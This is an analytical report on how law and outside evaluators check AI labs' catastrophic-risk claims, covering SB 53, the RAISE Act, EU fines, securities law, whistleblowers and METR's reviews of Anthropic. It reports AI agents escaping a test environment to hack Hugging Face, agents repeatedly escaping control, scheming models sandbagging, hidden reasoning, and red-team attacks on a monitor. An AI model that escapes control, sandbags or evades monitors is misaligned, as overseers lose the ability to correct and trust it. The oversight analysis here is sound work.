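Section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from making one about whether they are following their own frameworks. Because the ban includes misleading statements, it could cover palters, which mislead by using true statements, as well as lies.

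Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A lab that lied about whether its chatbot harms vulnerable users would not violate this ban, although it might violate other laws.

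The ban does not mention knowledge or intent. Instead, it exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A company needs both parts. Suppose the company in the earlier examples is a large frontier developer and publishes a 2% risk when the evidence supports 10%. If a court finds the figure materially false or misleading, the exemption should work like this:

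| Facts behind the 2% figure | Good faith? | Reasonable? | Exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company believes the risk is 6% | No | No | No |
| The company believes 2%, but only because it ignored ten failed trials | Yes | No | No |
| The company believes 2% after thorough tests that happened to miss the problem | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the middle row, nobody has lied. SB 53 therefore reaches some sincere self-serving bias as well as deliberate deception.

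The ban probably doesn't cover most sincere self-serving bias. The engineer who discarded four failed trials had a sound reason for discarding each, so a court might well consider the resulting 6% estimate reasonable. Kunda argued that people adopt convenient beliefs only to the extent that they can justify them, and this exemption protects estimates that are well justified. Experts also disagree widely about the risks of advanced AI, so it is hard to show that an optimistic estimate is unreasonable. The ban should work better against a lab that ran no tests than against one that ran many and interpreted them generously.

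A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers are also banned from misstating catastrophic risk, but the penalty section does not cover them. To address opponents' concerns, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and added the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

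### Risk reports that the public can't read

Labs often use their most capable models internally before releasing them. Under SB 53, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses.

These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office must give access only to staff who need them. An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to disclose these assessments publicly.

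Confidentiality might make labs more candid, since a frank summary is less likely to frighten customers if it stays private. But it also keeps the summary from the outside researchers and journalists most likely to notice an error. The ban on misleading statements seems to cover a false confidential summary, because it isn't limited to published statements. But the office would have to recognize that the summary was false without seeing the full assessment, unless the company volunteered the assessment or an employee came forward.

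The law lets companies redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the redacted information for five years, so an investigator who later becomes suspicious may still be able to get it.

### A dispute over a lab's own rules

In February 2026, in an early dispute over SB 53, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. The model was the first that OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework called for special safeguards at that level to prevent a model from acting deceptively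 or sabotaging safety research.

OpenAI replied that a model needed these safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in tests, and that its internal experts agreed. But it called the framework's wording "ambiguous". It also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that had sponsored SB 53, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

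If OpenAI's staff sincerely read the framework this way, a court would have to decide whether their reading was reasonable. The case also shows a weakness in holding companies to rules they write themselves, since a lab can leave its promises vague or change them later. SB 53 lets a company change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. California does not appear to have collected any penalty under SB 53. The state's first annual reports on safety incidents and whistleblower complaints under the law are due in January 2027.

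### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Citing Politico, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the attack did not trigger the law's disclosure or enforcement rules. Most incidents that labs must report under SB 53 involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

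OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. In August, it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It was the first major lab to request changes to the law, which it had opposed. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

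State attorneys general warned of "decisive action" in their August *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026). On November 16, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising robust monitoring and secure test environments. He says that in the weeks before the attack, the company "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had already escaped. Staff could have been part of a deception if they ignored the signs while the company kept promising close oversight, but they may have sincerely overrated their safeguards if they missed the signs. The state may not need to prove which happened, because California's unfair competition law generally requires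 it to show only that a statement was likely to mislead people.

The lawsuit also shows how hard it can be to get internal records. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. He says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of every incident it knew about. Discovery could give the state another way to find out what OpenAI's staff believed when the company made its promises.

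OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said California's lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the Attorney General.

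Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers dangerous. Other states are also using general laws. Florida's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of violating the state's trade practices law by falsely assuring ChatGPT users that the product was safe (Fortune, 2026). These laws can cover ordinary harms far below SB 53's threshold.

They can also lead to much larger penalties. California's unfair competition law allows only $2,500 per violation, but a court can count many violations. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, under this law and a similar one on false advertising. SB 53 does not define what counts as a single violation either, so the penalty for repeating a false claim in many documents is uncertain.

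### New York, Europe and Congress

New York's RAISE Act will not take effect until January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it closer to California's SB 53. The state's attorney general will be able to seek penalties for violations, including false statements, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A new office in New York's financial regulator will oversee these developers.

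The European Union can impose much larger fines. Under its AI Act, companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe must evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can impose these fines for negligent as well as intentional violations. It can also fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its information requests. A lab that sincerely but carelessly understates a risk to the Commission could therefore face a fine. This rule protects the regulator more directly than the public, whereas SB 53 also covers what a lab tells its customers and the press.

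The United States has no comparable federal law, and Congress could override the state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but by its own terms SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it.

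Proposals to override state rules were still under discussion in autumn 2026. At the end of September, AI executives met Trump to support a federal approach based on industry self-regulation, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). If Congress replaced SB 53 with voluntary commitments, states could still try to enforce their general laws against deceptive business practices, unless the federal law blocked those cases too.

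### What securities law adds

Anthropic has filed with the SEC, the US securities regulator. If it sells shares to the public, the rules in *Omnicare* will apply to any claims about the dangers of its models in its registration statement, so it could be liable even for a sincere opinion.

Directors and the banks selling the shares can be liable too, unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care. This gives people outside the safety team a personal reason to question its figures. Listed companies have legal protection for many forward-looking statements, but that protection does not apply to an initial public offering.

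Investors' claims could far exceed SB 53's penalties. Suppose a lab raises $10 billion by selling shares to the public, and the shares fall 10% below the offering price when investors learn that the lab understated a danger. Those investors could claim up to $1 billion, 1,000 times the maximum penalty for one SB 53 violation. The lab could reduce this amount by showing that other bad news caused part of the fall.

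Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta are listed companies that report regularly to the SEC. Securities fraud rules also cover private share sales, which is how OpenAI has raised much of its money. But investors in private sales usually have to prove scienter, which means intent to deceive or recklessness about the truth.

Securities law protects investors, so it deters only some misstatements of risk. A false claim has to matter to a reasonable investor, and shareholders can recover only their own losses, not the losses of other people harmed by a model. Companies can also protect themselves by listing every conceivable danger in general terms. A warning that "our models could cause serious harm" would give investors little idea whether the risk was 2% or 10%.

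### Whom SB 53 protects for speaking up

SB 53 also bans frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. These employees need reasonable cause for their belief, but they do not have to prove that anyone lied. If they sue, they must first show that their report probably contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

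Large developers must also give employees an anonymous internal channel for reports. They must send the reporting employee monthly updates on any investigation, and share the reports every quarter with all officers and directors except any the employee has accused.

The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill. An older California law protects other employees who report suspected violations of law, but it may not help a salesperson or an ordinary programmer who reports a danger that breaks no law. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticizes these late changes for narrowing eligibility and weakening the safeguards.

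SB 53's protection for employees also depends on who receives the report. The law protects reports to the state Attorney General, federal authorities, the employee's managers, and colleagues with the authority to investigate or fix the problem, but it does not list journalists or outside evaluators.

SB 53 offers whistleblowers no financial reward, although rewards seemed to work better than protection alone in Dyck and colleagues' research on corporate fraud. An AI lab employee can seek a reward from the SEC, but only for information about a violation of securities law.

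The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with bipartisan support, would cover contractors as well as employees. It would protect people who report AI security vulnerabilities and certain other dangers, even if no law has been broken, and it would stop companies from using employment contracts to waive these rights. The EU's general whistleblower rules have covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026.

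### OpenAI's exit agreements

Contracts can silence the people best placed to expose a lie. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo was one of those who refused.

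OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized and said the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares. OpenAI then released most former employees from the agreements. That July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that other contract terms had discouraged staff from contacting regulators and made them give up their right to rewards. OpenAI responded that its policy protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures.

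OpenAI later published its policy on raising concerns, which bans retaliation and offers staff an anonymous hotline. SB 53 now backs up part of it by forbidding contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. But neither lets employees share whatever confidential information they choose with outsiders, and this limit became important in 2026.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

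In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over alleged sharing of sensitive information. By October 2, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) had described reports that some of the information might have gone to an outside AI safety organization.

A week later, OpenAI publicly accused the three of a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not describe the violations in detail.

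The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought it in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak said talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

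These accounts do not establish what the researchers shared or whether OpenAI's rules allowed it. Labs have legitimate reasons to protect secrets, especially ones that would help someone steal or misuse a model, but evaluators rely on staff to explain what official documents leave out.

SB 53 might offer little protection to a safety researcher who tells METR about a danger. The researcher may well count as a covered employee, but telling METR isn't the same as telling a manager or the Attorney General. If the researcher had already raised the same danger with a manager and was later dismissed, the law could apply to that earlier report, and a court would have to decide whether it contributed to the dismissal.

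The effect on other staff depends only partly on which account is right. The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. In the earlier example of 20 employees who know that a claim is false, the chance that at least one would report it was 64%. If uncertainty about the rules cut each person's chance of reporting from 5% to 2%, that figure would fall to 33%. OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty without revealing any secrets by telling staff exactly what they may share with an approved evaluator.

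### Can a lie still pay?

Suppose a lab with annual revenue of $10 billion could gain $50 million by understating a risk. The expected cost of each penalty would be:

| Maximum penalty | Amount | Expected cost if detection is 1 in 3 | Expected cost if detection is 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $0.33 million | $0.1 million |
| RAISE Act, one later violation | $3 million | $1 million | $0.3 million |
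| EU fine of 3% of revenue | $300 million | $100 million | $30 million |

Only the EU fine would outweigh the gain, and only at the higher detection rate of one in three. That rate comes from research on corporate fraud, where auditors can check accounts against invoices and bank records. False claims about rare AI disasters are probably harder to detect. SB 53 alone would make this lie unprofitable only if it treated the lie as at least 150 violations at a one-in-three chance of detection, or 500 at one in ten.

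Even the smallest company that SB 53's penalties cover, with revenue of $500 million a year, takes in the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation in less than 18 hours. The largest labs could gain much more than that from a false claim. In October 2025, an employee share sale valued OpenAI at $500 billion, so a false claim that raised its value by 0.1% would have been worth $500 million.

Besides fines, a lab caught misstating risk may lose business customers who no longer trust it. Karpoff and colleagues found that companies caught misrepresenting their finances lost much more from reputational damage than from legal penalties. A court or regulator could also delay a product. If the lab in the table earned half its revenue from one model, suspending that model for 30 days would cost it about $410 million in sales. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market,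 so this threat may deter some labs more than the fine.

The person who writes a false report may have different incentives from the company. Suppose a manager owns shares that will rise by $2 million if a model comes out on time. SB 53's penalties fall on the company, so the manager could keep the whole gain even if the state detected the lie and imposed the maximum fine. Securities law can make individuals pay, but only if the false claim misleads investors.

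## What now corrects sincere bias in AI labs' risk assessments?

Fines and whistleblower protections don't stop a lab from publishing what its staff honestly believe, even if those beliefs are too optimistic. Such optimism has to be corrected by whoever checks the lab's risk report, its written assessment of the severe risks from its models. The law requires little checking. SB 53 requires a large developer to say to what extent it used outside evaluators, but doesn't require it to use any. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks signatories to let independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, but exempts a company that has looked for qualified evaluators and can't find any.

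### Who writes the report and who decides?

A lab's own employees usually write its risk reports. Anthropic piloted the format in October 2025 with a report by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) on the risk that its models might take harmful actions on their own initiative. By February 2026, Anthropic had published a report of about 100 pages on several kinds of catastrophic risk.

Labs also decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. At Anthropic in 2025, staff wrote a report on the model's capabilities, and the chief executive, the board and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer signed it off, according to *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to*, a comparison from that year. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the policy's 2026 version, the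 chief executive, another senior executive, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can each block a big advance in capabilities. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a group of senior staff makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and a board committee oversees them.

Most of these people have a stake in the answer. AI labs usually pay employees partly in shares, and crossing a threshold can commit the company to expensive safeguards or a delay. Anthropic's trust is the main exception, because its members hold no shares. The trust can appoint a majority of the company's board and request an outside review of a risk report, but it had not requested one for the August 2026 report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

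Other labs' written rules are generally weaker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' safety policies on 65 criteria. The criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, include how each company governs its decisions about risk. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the median was 18%. These scores measure what companies promise in writing, so a careful company with a vague policy would score badly.

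### Two reviews of one report

Anthropic had two groups review its 2025 pilot report and published both reviews with it. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal review for the company's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which looks for flaws in Anthropic's safety work. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, wrote the external review.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the procedure:

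1. Anthropic gave METR the full report, the version it planned to publish, and a draft of the internal review.
2. METR sent a checklist asking Anthropic to confirm the assumptions on which its own assessment would depend.
3. METR asked follow-up questions, which Anthropic's staff answered in writing or in interviews. One was whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it.
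4. METR rated each claim on its evidence and its reasoning, and classed each problem as minor, significant or critical. A critical problem was one likely to change the conclusion.
5. METR judged whether the planned redactions were justified and whether any of them concealed something important.

An early draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant problems. Anthropic then revised its report or explained itself, and the final version of the review listed nine minor and three significant problems, some of them new, and no critical ones. The review therefore meets a test suggested by American bank supervisors, which judges reviewers by whether their reviews have changed anything.

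Some of the remaining disagreements look like what motivated reasoning would produce. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was too unreliable for complicated sabotage, and cited as partial evidence that users could trick it into ignoring its rules. METR thought this was barely evidence, because a capable model can also be easy to trick. Anthropic also argued that a scheming model would gain little by pretending to be weak, since people would then use it less. METR replied that it might do so to mislead researchers about how fast AI was improving, or to wait for a better opportunity. In both cases, Anthropic had accepted a weak argument for a reassuring conclusion. These examples don't prove bias, because authors with no stake in the conclusion also add weak arguments to a good case.

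Anthropic and METR disagreed mainly about the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. Anthropic relied on this text as evidence of what the model was doing. METR thought the model could follow simple harmful impulses without writing them down, so it had slightly less confidence in the report. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

Internal reviewers know the company's methods and can talk to colleagues every day, but they work for the company they are assessing. METR's staff did not work for Anthropic, but they depended on it for most of the facts. METR acknowledged that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review, so the procedure was better suited to finding honest mistakes than concealed ones.

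### A sound conclusion on weak evidence

METR was more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed what Anthropic's February report said about automated research. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR agreed with this conclusion but said the report's evidence was inadequate to establish it.

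Anthropic based part of its case on a survey of its own staff about what the model could do. METR criticized the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how poorly people answer such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative. METR added that the report left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it.

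The sample size was probably a bigger problem than the miscount. Suppose a company asks 16 employees whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and 15 say no and one doesn't answer. Reporting "none of 16" instead of "none of 15" exaggerates the evidence only slightly. But even if one in ten employees across the company would have said yes, there is a 21% chance (0.9^15) that a sample of 15 would include none of them.

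The miscount favored the reassuring answer, as a self-serving error would. But Bénabou and Tirole's test is whether errors repeatedly go in the same direction, which one error can't show. A company with more such surveys could check by having them all recounted by someone who doesn't know which answer is convenient.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of later evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated a key field. A company that is right for poor reasons may be wrong about its next model if it reasons the same way. A reviewer who only says whether the conclusion is correct would miss this problem.

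METR published two versions of its review. The first covers Anthropic's report as METR originally received it, and the second anticipates the changes Anthropic planned to make. METR advised readers to use the first. The second, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Publishing both lets readers see how good the company's reasoning was before anyone corrected it.

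### Had research sped up by a factor of two?

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said about how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

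In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold its policy calls "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

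METR also made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. They concluded that the models' abilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them.

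Unlike Anthropic's figure, this one covers progress from every cause, and METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace of progress doubled, AI alone would therefore have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level. That makes METR's estimate compatible with both Anthropic's public statement and its private one.

The difference in wording shows that Anthropic was less certain in private than it sounded in public. Suppose its staff saw a 45% chance that the speed-up exceeded a factor of two. "Not yet by a factor of 2" would accurately report their best guess, but a reader would probably think the chance was much lower. If someone chose the public wording to create that impression, it was a palter. The wording could also have come from an editor shortening a technical passage, or from an effort to keep the underlying figures from competitors. The documents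 don't show which happened. Anthropic gave METR the private version, which would have been less likely if someone there had been trying to hide the difference.

The comparison is even less informative about sincere bias, which would affect both versions equally. Detecting that bias requires an estimate from someone without the same stake, and here the outside estimates were not consistently higher. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Outsiders can also underestimate a danger, especially when they can't see the most advanced models.

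It is also hard to say which answer suits Anthropic. A high speed-up could impress investors, but it could bring the company closer to a threshold at which it must take costly precautions. Researchers who believe that AI is dangerous might find a high figure easier to accept. Nobody can tell whether a person's errors are self-serving without knowing which answer that person wants.

### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

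METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic were an early form of embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside a company with access to its systems and staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case for it. Evaluators used to mainly test finished models shortly before release. Apollo, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, argues that such testing could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks come from models a lab already uses internally, and those risks depend on how well the lab supervises the models.

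In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work. OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations in November and published the protocols in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

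| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR, with SecureBio and Accenture on narrower terms | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Similar to an employee's, for METR | On site, within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | No veto over METR's conclusions | Assessors publish independently |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove certain sensitive information | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
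| Conflicts of interest | Evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially | Assessors disclose conflicts and observe cooling-off periods |

Anthropic's arrangement gives METR more freedom to investigate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that Anthropic can't block the team's conclusions. Anthropic could until recently. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact anything. Anthropic did neither, but the reviewers had seen only the report itself, so they could test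 its reasoning better than its facts.

OpenAI's assessors have narrower tasks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of whether OpenAI's own tests catch behavior such as deception and manipulation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will look for signs that models try to subvert OpenAI's control over them or their successors.

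NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, though he also praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily. A narrow scope makes it easier to protect secrets and finish on time. But if the company has to agree to each question, its staff can sincerely steer evaluators toward the risks they already take seriously and away from those they have overlooked.

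OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles OpenAI issued in September called for time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but less sense for a finding that the company's risk estimate is too low, because readers may be relying on that estimate in the meantime.

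Apollo secured what it calls "meta-transparency" rights, which let it publicly explain the conditions it worked under and how they limited its findings. These rights address the danger that an evaluator's approval will make a claim more believable than the evaluator's access justifies.

OpenAI's protocol also covers employee discussions and attestation, which is a company's formal statement that something is true. METR's checklist for the 2025 pilot report was similar, and METR had also used one for OpenAI's GPT-5. If a lab attests that it has given an evaluator every relevant test, a later discovery of missing tests is evidence of a false statement. Without the attestation, the lab could say that nobody had asked. The attestation also makes someone at the lab look for the tests, which may turn up results that people had forgotten. But an employee who sincerely considers a failed test irrelevant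 could still sign without disclosing it. A better attestation would list every test the lab had run, including those it considered invalid.

Evaluators also learn from conversations that no attestation covers, and the dismissals at OpenAI may have made its staff more cautious about what they tell evaluators.

### What Anthropic redacted

Giving evaluators access to evidence does not guarantee that the public will see it. METR's evaluators say in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential details that could help its competitors move faster.

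If Anthropic has found a way to speed up AI research, publishing the details could help competitors build dangerous models sooner, so there is a legitimate safety reason for the redactions as well as a commercial one. The safety reason is also very convenient, because the same evidence may be what would most alarm regulators. Someone who sincerely believes the redactions are justified may still redact too much, just as the engineer found good reasons to discard failed trials but never checked the successful ones for faults.

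METR partly made up for the redactions by publishing a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. METR said the public therefore had to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal.

The evidence METR could publish was also consistent with other conclusions. Its central measure was a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into a single number. By this measure, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. Readers can't fully check METR's reasons for settling on about two.

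The redactions in the 2025 pilot had mattered much less. METR judged them reasonable and found that only a few affected its assessment, and Anthropic added a summary of the missing details at METR's recommendation. Labs can usually publish evidence that a model is too weak to be dangerous. By 2026, however, the question was whether models were accelerating AI research, and evidence of that is commercially valuable. If this pattern continues, labs will redact more as their models become more dangerous.

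One remedy is to have an official with no stake in the company decide what stays secret, weighing the company's reason for each redaction against the public's interest in the evidence. Congress could also see the material without publishing it. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, though a subpoena would help only if lawmakers had experts to interpret the material.

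### Is METR independent enough?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), published the month before the October terms, argues that METR can't restrain Anthropic because it isn't meaningfully independent, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that financial auditors with such close personal ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

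METR's conduct answers part of this criticism. It publicly rejected the evidence in Anthropic's February report, questioned the wording of the August one and objected to having to rely on redacted evidence. It took no payment from Anthropic for the acceleration study, and its website lists about $71 million in funding commitments over six months in 2026, so it would not go bankrupt if one lab refused to work with it. When Anthropic offered a METR team member a job, METR disclosed the offer and that the person had declined it, and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

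These points show that METR is willing to disagree, but not that it disagrees as often as a more distant evaluator would. As with the forensic psychologists, a slant may be visible only when many judgments are averaged. METR depends on labs for access rather than fees, and acknowledges that criticizing redactions could affect its future access. Anthropic also gave METR free use of its AI models, which METR used mostly to analyze data. Evaluators who share friends, offices and professional beliefs with a lab's staff may also make the same mistakes, even without pressure from the company.

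Shared beliefs do not necessarily favor the lab. Many people at METR became evaluators because they worry about advanced AI, which could lead them to overestimate risks. This is a reason to want evaluators with different views, including skeptics of these dangers and people who think labs should stop.

Gyges' argument about authority is harder to answer. Midway through the acceleration study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. The company thus decided what the evaluators could examine, which a bank can't do with a government examiner. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about the division of computing power, so there is no sign that Anthropic was suppressing a bad result.

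Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, who have not always stayed independent despite their legal powers. After the financial crisis, the finance scholar David Beim led a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks they oversaw. METR has weaker powers than those supervisors and similar reasons to stay on good terms with its hosts. Rotating evaluators and having a second team check their work from outside could help, as the separate monitoring team did at the rating agency that Griffin and Tang studied.

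*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is too early to talk of auditing AI risk, because companies don't make standardized claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and a lab's training may just have taught the model to do well on the tests. A financial auditor with a conflict of interest at least has accounting standards to follow. Without standards, even an independent evaluator's verdict depends on personal judgment, so Cotra wants the evidence to be public. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says in EconoTimes that expertise and tests that others can repeat matter as well as access.

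Adversarial tests can provide firmer evidence than an overall estimate of risk. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic that spring. A monitor's designers can't easily explain away a successful attack, however sincerely they believed the monitor would work. But three weeks of failed attacks would not have shown that the monitor was safe.

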